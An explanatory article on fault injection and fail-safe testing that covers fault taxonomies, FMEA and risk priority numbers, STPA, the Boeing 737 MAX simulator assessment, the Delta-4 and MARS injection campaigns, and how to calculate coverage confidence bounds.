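# Fault injection and fail-safe testing: measuring how systems behave when something goes wrong

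## What it means to measure behavior under failure

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. Engineers cut a wire, flip a bit in memory, give a program invalid input or disconnect it from the network, and then record what happens. Fail-safe testing checks specifically whether the system ends up in a state where it can do no serious harm. Builders of railway signals, chemical plants, cars and large internet services all do some version of this, because a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a system will behave when part of it fails.

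Suppose two controllers, A and B, each fill a storage tank with flammable liquid. Each reads a level sensor once a second and closes the inlet valve when the tank is 90% full. For a year they do this equally well, and the plant's production records show no difference between them. Then, with both tanks 62% full, the sensor cables break. Controller A detects that no new reading has arrived, closes the valve and sounds an alarm. Controller B keeps using the last reading it received, so the control room display still shows 62% and the valve stays open until the tank overflows.

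### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides most of the vocabulary for describing what happened to the two tanks. In its taxonomy, a *failure* is an event, visible from outside the system, in which the service delivered departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to have been.

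On tank B, the broken cable is a fault, and the stored value of 62% becomes an error as soon as the true level moves away from it. The failure comes later, when the level passes 90% and the valve does not close. If an operator had happened to stop the filling at 80%, the error would not have caused a failure. Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause one, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it, or because a spare component makes up for it. Somebody who counts only failures will miss these errors and will credit the system for outcomes that were due to luck.

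Controller B also has an internal fault. Its program never checks how old a reading is. This omission was in the code from the start, but it was *dormant*, meaning that it produced no error until the right conditions made it *active*. On this account, an external fault can do damage only where an internal fault already exists. Tank A, for example, did not overflow when its cable broke too.

The chain also repeats at each larger level of a system. Loss of the signal is a failure of the sensor unit, and it is a fault for the controller. The controller's failure is in turn a fault in the plant. The statement "the system handled the fault" therefore means little unless testers have defined the system's boundary, which they have to do before the test starts.

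The broken cable on tank B is a random fault and the missing check is a systematic one, and this difference determines what sort of number anyone can attach to each. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines the distinction in terms of failures, and Ladkin (2018) quotes its definitions in full in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. Nobody can say when a given cable will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of cables is fairly steady, and engineers can predict it with reasonable accuracy.

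A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, design or code. Repairing the broken part does not usually cure it. If a technician replaces B's cable, the controller will still respond the same way at the next break, as will every other controller running that program. The only remedy is to change whatever contains the mistake, such as the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. According to the standard's notes, nobody can accurately predict the rate of such failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

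According to another of those notes, simulating the cause of a systematic failure can bring the failure about. An engineer who wants to know about controller B can unplug the cable instead of waiting for corrosion. This works best where the trigger is simple. Avizienis and colleagues observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive and become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. A test may miss such a fault on one run and trigger it on the next, with no visible change in between.

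### Loud and silent failures

Controllers A and B both failed, because both delivered less than the plant needed. A's job was to fill the tank, and it stopped doing so. The difference is that A failed in a way that was easy to notice, while B failed silently.

A loud failure produces an alarm, an error message or a refusal to continue, while a silent failure gives a wrong result that looks normal. Avizienis and colleagues call these *signaled* and *unsignaled* failures and reserve "silent failure" for a system that produces no output, but it is now common to use the term for unsignaled wrong results. Schirmeier (2026), in *Microkernel-Based Operating Systems*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Dresden, names silent data corruption as the worst-case failure mode and advises students to make systems "Fail fast!" In the case of tank B, there is no alarm to give anyone a reason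 to stop, so the display shows the wrong level of 62%, the operator believes it, and any program that plans deliveries from the tank levels uses it.

An error detector can itself fail, either by missing a real loss of function or by signaling one that never happened. A controller that shut the valve and rang the bell every time a reading came a tenth of a second late would never fail silently, but operators would probably disconnect it within a week. A tester therefore has to compare each alarm, and each absence of one, with what was actually wrong, rather than just count alarms.

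This is one practical advantage of injecting the fault deliberately, since the tester then knows it is there. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) defines a fail-safe property that a test rig can check automatically. The property is false if the injected fault becomes active and the system signals no error, and true otherwise. A passes this test and B does not.

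If A had sounded its alarm but left the valve open, the tank's safety would have depended on someone being in the control room. But A also put the tank into a *safe state*, a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. The entry *fail-safe* (2017) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, requires only that a system be able to enter or remain in a safe state if a failure occurs. Which state is safe depends on the process. A closed valve is safe for a tank that might overflow, but could be disastrous on a pipe that carries cooling water. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop, so their designers have to make sure the essential service continues.

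### Why normal operation says so little

Suppose that a sensor cable breaks once every ten years on average. A buyer who tries controller B for a year has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no break, and would then learn only that B fills tanks well. A buyer who did see a break would most likely see just one, which is weak evidence for a general claim. Observing thirty natural breaks would take about 300 tank-years.

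This problem is acute for protective hardware, because some of it does nothing until it is needed. Chemical plants have separate sets of sensors, logic and valves that step in when the main process goes wrong. British inspectors of this equipment use *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator. Some failures of the equipment are safe and easy to notice because they shut down the plant for no reason. Others are dangerous. For example, a valve can seize open without anyone noticing because it hasn't had to close. Unless an automatic diagnostic catches the failure, the valve stays stuck. The probability that such a failure is already present rises with time until something reveals it and someone repairs it. For equipment that rarely has to act, HSE describes the purpose of periodic testing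 as finding dangerous failures before the equipment is needed.

Even deliberate tests leave gaps. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which nobody can test directly without destroying them.

Redundancy can make a good operating record misleading. A plant whose three level sensors vote on the reading can lose one with no visible change in service. Avizienis and colleagues warn that a design that masks faults without also detecting them may hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy.

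Candea and Fox point out in *Crash-Only Software* (2003) that recovery code has to run flawlessly in situations that seldom occur and that developers find hard to simulate, and that it is often unreliable as a result. They proposed building programs that can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering, so that every ordinary start runs some of the recovery code.

In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) studied how often developers' tests trigger exceptions, the signals Python code raises when it cannot proceed in the usual way. They ran the test suites of 25 widely used Python systems and recorded every exception. The suites called 5,372 methods (named units of code) a total of 17.9 million times, and 21.4% of the methods raised an exception at least once. Among those methods, the median one raised an exception in 10% of its calls, and a quarter did so in 1% of calls or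 fewer. In the most lopsided case, a method in the code checker Pylint was called about 1.28 million times and raised an exception only once, in a call involving a malformed message.

An exception is not always a sign of trouble. About a fifth of the exception-raising methods raised one in more than half of their calls, and Hora and Fraser note that for some methods this is normal behavior. Many of the methods that raised no exception may have had none to raise. Nor does a low share of calls prove that the tests are poor, since one well-chosen call can be enough to check a simple error path. The counts do establish that a very large volume of test activity can contain very little exceptional behavior. This is true even in test suites, where developers can trigger exceptions deliberately, while a program in service raises one only when the conditions for it occur.

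The more often a fault occurs, the more operators can learn from ordinary use about how a system handles it. A phone network loses messages constantly, so its operators learn a great deal about how it copes with lost messages by watching it run, but almost nothing about how it would cope with a fire in the exchange.

### Two reasons to inject a fault

Fault injection removes the need to wait for faults to occur on their own. Arlat and colleagues, at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, describe it as a way of speeding up the occurrence of errors and failures. They also describe faults as the proper inputs to fault-handling mechanisms. Just as testing a calculator requires pressing its keys, testing such a mechanism requires giving it faults to handle.

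A fault injection test can serve two purposes. In *fault removal*, the tester looks for defects in the fault handling so that someone can fix them. In *fault forecasting*, the tester estimates how well the fault handling will work in operation, for example what proportion of faults it will deal with correctly (known as coverage) and how long it will take to detect them.

Pulling the same cable can serve either purpose, but a good test for one may be a bad test for the other. For removal, one experiment on controller B is enough. The engineer unplugs the sensor, watches the valve stay open and goes to find the missing check. It makes sense to pick the worst faults available, even if they are rare. Forecasting needs many experiments, and Arlat and colleagues recommend statistically sampling both the faults and the workload from what the system should meet in operation, to minimize bias. If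 a team injects the ten worst faults it can think of and the controller mishandles six, the team may have found six defects, but the result doesn't show that the controller will mishandle 60% of the faults that occur in the field.

Once the engineers fix the problems they found, the old estimate no longer applies, because the controller has changed. A forecast describes only how the system will probably respond if a fault occurs, so estimating the risk of an overflow also requires knowing how often cables break.

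In practice the purposes overlap. When Arlat and colleagues injected physical faults into a prototype of Delta-4, a European fault-tolerant computer architecture, they mainly wanted estimates. The experiments also tested design assumptions, including that a failing component would stop sending data rather than send bad data. The findings influenced the architecture's development, but only in its final phases.

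### Safety apart from performance

Suppose the sensor cables on both tanks have a loose connection, and the signal drops out for a few seconds every week. Controller A stops filling each time and waits for someone to reset it. Controller B carries on with a value that is a few seconds old, which is nearly always harmless, and by the end of the year it has moved more liquid. A buyer who judged the two by throughput would prefer B, and so might a buyer who used a single score combining throughput and safety. Avizienis and colleagues list availability (readiness to give correct service) and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences) as separate attributes of a system, and cite them as an example of attributes that can conflict.

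The basic reason to measure safety independently of performance is to identify systems that work well but fail badly, since people are most likely to buy and rely on these. A safety figure that can rise only when performance rises can't be used to identify them.

A measure of behavior under failure should be able to give a low score to a system that performs well in normal operation but responds badly to faults. This independence doesn't require the measure to be unrelated to general ability. A more capable controller might notice that a pump is running while the level reading stays the same, and infer that the sensor has failed. Its greater ability would then make it safer, and a measure that showed no connection between the two would be wrong.

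*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that many benchmarks meant to test AI safety correlate highly with general capability. It is therefore unclear whether testers can measure a model's response to a failed tool or a missing input separately from its capability, or whether such tests mostly measure capability.

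## Choosing which faults to test with failure mode and effects analysis

Controller A closed its valve because the broken cable stopped the readings. If the sensor had instead stuck at its last value and kept sending 62% every second, the readings would have arrived on time, A's check would have passed, and tank A would have overflowed too. A tester who only cuts cables would not discover this failure.

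Before deciding what to break, engineers need a list of the ways each part can fail. They usually make one using *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. A team goes through the design part by part and records each way the part can fail (its *failure modes*) in a table, with one row per failure mode. Each row also describes what would happen as a result and how someone would detect the failure.

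The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. It has since spread to cars, medical devices and software, but its basic logic has not changed, according to *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Perreault and Gallegos, 2026). Accounts of its history differ. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that some writers credit Ford with creating FMEA in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then.

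Complaints about FMEA also go back decades. The foreword to the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard in force until 1998, says that probably the greatest criticism of the method is its limited use in improving designs, and attributes this to teams doing the analysis late and in isolation. Perreault and Gallegos think that FMEA in industry has increasingly become a "paperwork" exercise. Their evidence is four rows from one medical device manufacturer, which is weak support for a claim about industry in general, but some of the rows are revealing.

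### One row, worked in full

A compressor fills a vessel with gas. The controller reads a pressure sensor once a second and closes the inlet valve at 6 bar. The vessel can withstand 8 bar, and at full flow the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second. The row for a stuck sensor might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Pressure sensor; reports vessel pressure to the controller |
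| Failure mode | Output sticks at its last value |
| Local effect | Sensor keeps sending the same plausible reading |
| System effect | Inlet valve stays open; pressure passes 8 bar and the vessel may burst |
| Severity | Category I, catastrophic (may cause death) |
| Detection | Checks for missing or out-of-range readings do not reveal it; comparison with a second sensor would |
| Injection test | Hold the signal at 5.9 bar while the true pressure keeps rising |
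| Pass criterion | Controller commands the valve to close and sounds an alarm within 10 seconds; true pressure stays below 8 bar |

The severity category comes from the 1980 military standard, which bases it on the worst potential consequence. The last two rows of the table turn the analysis into a test plan. This use of FMEA is well established. The Department of Defense required contractors to use it to define special tests, and the current car industry standard from SAE International (2021) covers how information passes from a design FMEA to the planning of validation tests.

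The time limit depends on how fast the pressure rises and how long the valve takes to close. The sensor could stick at any reading, but a fault is most dangerous just before the controller would have closed the valve. From 5.9 bar, the pressure takes 21 seconds to reach 8 bar. If the valve needs 5 seconds to close, the controller has at most 16 seconds to detect the fault and send the command, so a limit of 10 seconds leaves some margin. The tester also needs a separate gauge, since the sensor under test no longer gives the true pressure.

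Another run is necessary with a healthy sensor and a steady pressure. A controller that raised an alarm whenever the reading stayed the same for ten seconds would pass the first test, but it would shut down the plant every time the pressure settled.

The row exists only if someone on the team thinks of it. The military standard's checklist of typical failure conditions includes premature operation, intermittent operation, loss of output and degraded output. A stuck reading fits loosely under the last of these, but an analyst who didn't know that sensors stick could easily miss it. Engineers know from long experience how pressure sensors fail, but they have no comparable record for learned AI components. One row in Perreault and Gallegos covers an AI algorithm that finds borders in medical video. The failure mode is "Incorrect border identification", and the stated cause is that the algorithm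 cannot accurately identify boundaries.

### Adding failure rates

To estimate risk, engineers also need to know how often each failure mode occurs and how often automatic diagnostics detect it. Adding both to each row produces a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis*. The figures below, in failures per billion hours, are made up, but the arithmetic is standard.

| Failure mode | Rate | Safe | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, undetected |
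|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks at last value | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Signal lost | 300 | 0 | 297 | 3 |
| Reads too high | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads too low | 250 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 497 | 253 |

A falsely high reading counts as safe here because it makes the controller close the valve early. It would be dangerous on a pipe where the hazard was low pressure. The main metrics in safety standards are diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction, which are both ratios of the totals in the bottom row.

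In this example, a lost signal is the most frequent failure and the easiest to test, because the tester only has to unplug a cable. But it accounts for only 3 of the 253 dangerous failures that would go unnoticed. A stuck reading accounts for 100, assuming diagnostics catch half of all stuck readings. That detection rate is an engineer's estimate until someone measures it by freezing the signal under many different conditions and counting how often the diagnostics catch it.

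### Ranking the rows

An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, too many for most teams to act on. Teams traditionally rank them by *risk priority number* (RPN). The team scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and for detection, where a high score means existing checks would probably miss the problem. Multiplying the three scores gives an RPN from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest-scoring rows.

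*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes two failures with the same risk priority number (RPN) of 120. The first threatens life, but the checks for it are excellent (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). Customers would barely notice the second, but the checks for it are very poor or absent (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). The RPN gives a team no reason to deal with the life-threatening failure first.

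The product has no clear meaning because the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose failure P scores 8, 3 and 3, for an RPN of 72, and failure Q scores 4, 5 and 4, for an RPN of 80. Q comes first. If the people who wrote the severity scale had labeled P's level 9 instead of 8, while keeping all the levels in the same order, P would have scored 81 and come first, even though neither failure had changed.

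Multiplying the scores also means that one optimistic guess can hide a serious problem. One of the medical device rows covered a processor that could not keep up with an image stabilization algorithm, which would crash the system. The team gave this failure a severity of 8, an occurrence of 5 and a detection of 1, because it expected integration tests with "extreme" images to catch the problem. The RPN was 40, and the team accepted the risk. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the problem in a later release. A detection score of 10 would have made the RPN 400.

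Another row from the same manufacturer scored 200. Its failure mode was that the system shuts down when it overheats. Perreault and Gallegos note that this describes the intended use of the temperature monitor and does not define a failure. Nobody could derive a sensible test from the row.

Practitioners had long known about the weakness with severity, and according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020), the older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019), a North American industry body, then announced that its joint handbook with VDA, the German car industry association, would replace the RPN with *action priority*, which teams look up in a table instead of calculating. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. It assigns High priority to the deadly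 failure in Barsalou's two rows and Low priority to the trivial one.

A High rating means that the team must improve the design or process, or document a strong reason not to. Medium means that it should do one or the other, and Low requires no action. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see whether switching from RPN to action priority would save work. Teams that acted on both High and Medium rows would take as many actions as teams that acted on every RPN of 100 or more. They would take fewer only if they acted on High rows alone. Action priority still depends on the same three judgments as RPN, so an unjustified detection score can distort it too.

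The handbook also added a chapter on monitoring and system response. The ordinary detection score mostly concerns whether inspections and tests will catch a problem before the product ships. The new chapter covers whether a vehicle detects a fault while being driven and how it responds, which is much closer to what a fault injection test measures.

### Two faults at once

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that FMEA is limited because it considers only single component failures, which is mostly true. The 1980 military standard requires analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system. But if nobody could detect the failure, they must also look for a second failure that would make the combination critical or catastrophic.

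Suppose the gas vessel has a relief valve that should open at 7.5 bar but has seized shut. Nothing looks different until the pressure reaches 7.5 bar. Under the exception, the analyst has to consider the seized valve together with the stuck sensor, and the tester should freeze the sensor in a simulation where the relief valve doesn't open.

Considering pairs of failures only when at least one is undetectable keeps the number of cases manageable. A system with 200 failure modes has 19,900 possible pairs. If 20 of the modes are undetectable, combining each of them with every other mode gives at most 3,980 cases. But this works only if the detection column is right. If the team wrongly assumes that operators would notice a seized relief valve, it will miss the pairs that combine that failure with a detectable one.

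### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). She argues that methods built around component failure miss a growing class of accidents, in which the parts all work as designed but interact unsafely.

Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original tests. The two reacted and gave off gas. Liquid in a separation vessel then rose above its maximum level, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the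 gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

An FMEA of that protection system would probably have one row for failing to close and another for closing without cause. At Moerdijk the system closed when it was supposed to, so neither row describes the accident, and injecting either fault would not have revealed the danger. A tester would have had to leave all the equipment working and create a high liquid level and a buildup of gas at the same time.

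Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that control a system. Analysts ask how each command could be unsafe, for instance by being missing or late, and then look for causes, which need not include a broken part. For the gas vessel, the command to close the valve could come too late because of a stuck sensor or a badly chosen pressure limit.

Leveson acknowledges that few scientific studies compare STPA with the older methods. The one she considers best compared it with HAZOP, an established method in which a team works through deviations such as "no flow", at a fertilizer plant. Neither team knew about a hydrogen fire that occurred once the plant was running. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve cutoff that contributed to the fire. The STPA team, which was less than half the size, identified the cause. The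 result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and the study did not include FMEA.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and found that FMEA did about as well as STPA. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. They found about the same number of software hazards, but STPA gave more detailed causes, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found were component interaction hazards. Together they identified 30 distinct hazards, so a team using only one method would have missed more than a quarter of them.

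Some practitioners accept part of Leveson's criticism but don't want to switch methods. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argued that the aircraft industry's standard process is of limited use for complex modern designs. An earlier version of their comparison had prompted a debate on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Squair (2014) objected that this version relied on a worked example with known problems, but agreed with its criticism of the focus on failure. Another engineer in the thread preferred to improve the existing methods step by step, but conceded that FMEA has no reliable way to check whether a finished analysis is adequate.

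### What Boeing simulated

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function called MCAS responded as designed to a false sensor reading. MCAS moved the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when either of two sensors showed too high an *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

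Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and had tested pilots' responses in an engineering flight simulator. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the test in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column became harder to hold and the instruments showed the nose going down.

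Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to this movement regardless of the cause. It therefore did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, and the pilots did not experience the other effects of one. Those effects include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit show different airspeeds and altitudes. The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover these effects either.

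Boeing assumed, consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, that pilots would recognize the movement and act immediately. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". On the Lion Air flight, the stick shaker and both alerts were active while the crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same false reading. They cut off power to the stabilizer motor only after several such movements, but landed safely. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on these two flights and the Ethiopian one differed from Boeing's assumptions.

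The simulator tests did not present pilots with all the alerts, so they do not show what the pilots would have done in that situation and could not support Boeing's assumption about it. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

In FMEA terms, Boeing injected one of the effects instead of the failure mode. Single-fault analysis could have covered this case, because one bad sensor was enough to produce both the stabilizer movement and the alerts. A complete FMEA row for that sensor would arguably have listed all of these effects. Leveson's point also applies, because MCAS did what its designers had specified.

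A test of the gas vessel could easily repeat this mistake. Overwriting the pressure value inside the controller is quicker than intercepting the signal from the sensor. But if the control room display reads the sensor directly, it will keep showing the true pressure during the test, when in a real failure it would also be stuck at 5.9 bar. An operator may then see the true pressure and close the valve.

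## Injecting faults and estimating coverage

Freezing a pressure sensor once shows how the controller responded that time. To estimate what share of all sensor faults the controller would handle, testers need a *campaign*, a series of experiments (often thousands) in which they vary the fault, its timing and the work the system is doing. Arlat and colleagues describe a campaign using four sets: the faults, the activations (the inputs and workload that exercise the system while the fault is present), the readouts (the raw observations) and the measures (the numbers computed from them).

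### The Delta-4 campaign

Their campaign on the Delta-4 prototype had all four. The prototype was a network of four nodes, each with a host computer and a network controller. Each controller had self-checking circuits that had to disconnect the node if the controller developed an error. Messaging software on the controllers had to keep the remaining nodes consistent, for example by ensuring that a message reached either all of them or none. The team injected faults into one controller and watched all four nodes.

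| Set | In the Delta-4 campaign |
|---|---|
| Faults | Up to three pins at a time forced to 0 or 1, on 86 chips of the controller board; mostly intermittent faults, with some transient and permanent ones |
| Activations | Two types of message traffic between the nodes, with various traffic profiles |
| Readouts | Whether the fault took effect (from current sensors), whether the faulty node disconnected itself, whether the healthy nodes stayed consistent, and when |
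| Measures | Coverage, the time from fault to error, and the time from error to detection |

The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of continuous running. The test rig automatically reset crashed nodes and started the next experiment.

### Sorting the outcomes

The readouts place each experiment on a path through a small graph. An injected fault either becomes active, producing an error, or stays dormant. The self-checking circuits either detect the error or miss it. Finally, the system either tolerates the error or fails.

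The designers intended the system to detect and then tolerate every active fault. But a system can detect an error and still fail because recovery goes wrong. It can also miss an error and fail, or miss an error and apparently tolerate it. This last outcome is hard to interpret because an unmonitored mechanism may have removed the error, or the error may still have been in the system when the experiment ended and could have caused a failure later. Arlat and colleagues suggest that a cautious analyst can count these cases as failures.

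In the Delta-4 campaign, 93% of injected faults became active. The other 7% produced no errors for the system to handle, so the team left them out when it calculated coverage per error.

Suppose testers inject 1,000 faults, of which 400 stay dormant, and the system handles 588 of the 600 resulting errors. Its coverage per error is 98%. Counting the dormant faults as successes gives a coverage per fault of 98.8%, which testers could raise further by injecting more faults into memory that no program reads. An engineer can estimate the rate of system failures from either figure, by multiplying 2% by the rate of errors or 1.2% by the rate of faults. Multiplying 1.2% by the rate of errors would understate the failure rate by 40%.

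The length of the experiments also affects the coverage estimate. Let C(t) be the probability that the system has detected an error within time t of the fault. C(t) can only rise as t increases, and it levels off at a final value, which is below 100% if the system never detects some errors. An experiment that stops at time T can only estimate C(T). If a detector eventually catches 97% of errors but takes more than five minutes over 2% of them, five-minute experiments will estimate its coverage at about 95%. Stopping early therefore biases the coverage estimate downward. It also makes the average detection time look shorter than it is, because the slowest detections are missing. Arlat and colleagues advise running preliminary experiments to choose a suitable T.

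Stopping an experiment early biases the coverage estimate downward only if testers count a fault as covered when the system does something, such as signal an error. If they count a fault as covered when no failure occurs, stopping early biases the estimate upward, because a hidden error can still cause a failure after the experiment ends.

### What the team found

The campaign exposed bugs in the messaging software, so the team tested several releases of it. The team also tested two versions of the controller. In the table below, a fault "spreads" if it also causes healthy nodes to drop out of the network.

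| Configuration | Tolerated | Spread to 1 node | Spread to 2 | Spread to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, software 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking, software 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Duplicated circuits, software 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

Debugging the software raised coverage by about five percentage points. The larger improvement came with a new controller whose duplicated circuits checked each other. The software changed at the same time, but partial tests of version 2.5 on the old controller gave about the same results as version 2.3, so the hardware accounts for most of that improvement.

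In the final configuration, the system failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 active faults. The 95% confidence limits on its coverage were 99.34% and 99.70%. Arlat and colleagues used these figures in a mathematical model of the whole network to predict its mean time to first failure. They put it at 2,000 times that of a single node if the network could survive losing two nodes at once, and at 500 times if any multiple loss would bring it down. Although the coverage limits were only about a third of a percentage point apart, they meant that the figure of 2,000 could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000, a fivefold range.

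### What each injection technique can reach

Forcing pins is only one way to inject a fault. In *The Art of Fault Injection*, Benso and Di Carlo (2011) divide the alternatives into hardware, software, simulated and hybrid injection. Hardware injection physically disturbs the equipment, software injection uses a program to change stored values or instructions, and simulated injection alters a model of the system. Hybrid injection combines these methods.

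| Technique | What it can disturb | Control over place and time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-ion radiation | Bits deep inside a chip | Little over place, none over time | Needs a vacuum chamber and can destroy the chip |
| Forcing pins | Signals entering and leaving chips | Good over place, some over time | Difficult with fast, highly integrated chips |
| Electromagnetic bursts | Signal and power lines near the target | Little over place, some over time | Hard to reproduce |
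| Software | Data and instructions that programs can address | Good | Cannot reach some registers and caches |
| Simulation | Anything in the model | Complete | Slow, and only as realistic as the model |

Simulation is the only one of these that engineers can use before the hardware exists, but the number of runs grows quickly. In *Alternatives to Fault Injections for Early Safety/Security Evaluations*, Leveugle, Portolan and colleagues give the example of a circuit with 1,000 gates and a test that lasts 100 nanoseconds. Injecting one fault per gate per nanosecond would take 100,000 runs, and real chips have far more gates. Modeling the circuit as registers instead of gates makes each run at least a hundred times faster, but it leaves out timing and how disturbances travel through the gates. In these models, testers flip bits in the registers, which also represents gate disturbances that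 leave a wrong value in a register.

The choice of technique can change the conclusion. In *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) applied the other four techniques in the table to MARS, a fault-tolerant computer developed in Vienna. In every experiment, MARS ran the same program, which kept a simulated ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plane. The computer had checks in its hardware and system software, as well as "end-to-end" checks, which added checksums to messages and ran each task twice to compare the results.

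The end-to-end checks caught less than 4% of the errors caused by each physical technique. When the team flipped bits in the program's stored data, they caught more than 95% of the errors, and the hardware checks caught less than 5%. Flipping bits in the program's instructions gave results in between. When the researchers switched off the end-to-end checks, more wrong messages escaped from the computer, especially under radiation and when the bit flips were in instructions. A team that used only pin forcing might have dropped these checks as nearly useless.

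A technique may also inject something other than what the testers intended. Running a task twice should reveal a momentary disturbance, because it would affect only one run. Yet with both end-to-end checks on, 0.5% of the errors from irradiating the main processor still led to wrong messages. The researchers suspected that radiation had sometimes left part of the chip stuck long enough to spoil both runs in the same way. They added a third run with a known correct answer, and after that the system sent no wrong messages. This supported their explanation but did not prove it, because adding the third run also changed the software.

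### Calculating a confidence bound

If testers activate n faults and the system mishandles x of them, the natural estimate of coverage is

ĉ = 1 − x/n

This is a probability per error, unlike the diagnostic coverage in safety standards, which is a ratio of failure rates.

The estimate alone can be very misleading when failures are rare. A system that handles ten errors out of ten has an estimated coverage of 100%, but so does one that handles 10,000 out of 10,000. Testers therefore also need a lower confidence bound. If the true coverage is c and the experiments are independent, the probability of seeing x or fewer escapes (mishandled errors) is

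P = Σ C(n, k) (1 − c)ᵏ cⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k experiments out of n. The 95% lower bound is the value of c that makes P equal 0.05. If the true coverage were any lower, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing so few escapes.

With no escapes, the equation becomes cⁿ = 0.05, and the bound is about 1 − 3/n. Three hundred errors without an escape are therefore enough to claim 99% coverage, and 3,000 are enough to claim 99.9%.

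When no faults escape, the usual method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors fails because the estimated standard error is zero. The resulting interval puts coverage at exactly 100%, even after ten experiments. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, examined when this kind of approximation is valid for coverage estimates.

### How much coverage is enough

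Suppose a system has two identical units and needs only one of them to work. Each unit fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the failures are independent, and repairs are impossible during a 10-hour mission.

Each unit has a probability of about 0.001 of failing during the mission, so the probability of losing both is about 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. But the system can also go down after a single failure if it doesn't detect the failure or doesn't switch correctly to the healthy unit. The probability that at least one unit fails is about 0.002, so the probability of an uncovered first failure is about 0.002(1 − c).

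If coverage is 99%, this comes to 0.00002, 20 times the risk of losing both units. Arlat and colleagues note that imperfect coverage is generally a much greater danger than running out of spares, especially on missions that are short compared with the average time between faults. Whether the system handles a fault usually matters much more than how quickly it does so.

Adding a third unit would make this system worse. The risk of losing all three would be negligible, but the system could mishandle the failure of any of three units instead of two. The risk of an uncovered first failure would rise to 0.00003, which is higher than the total risk of about 0.000021 with two units.

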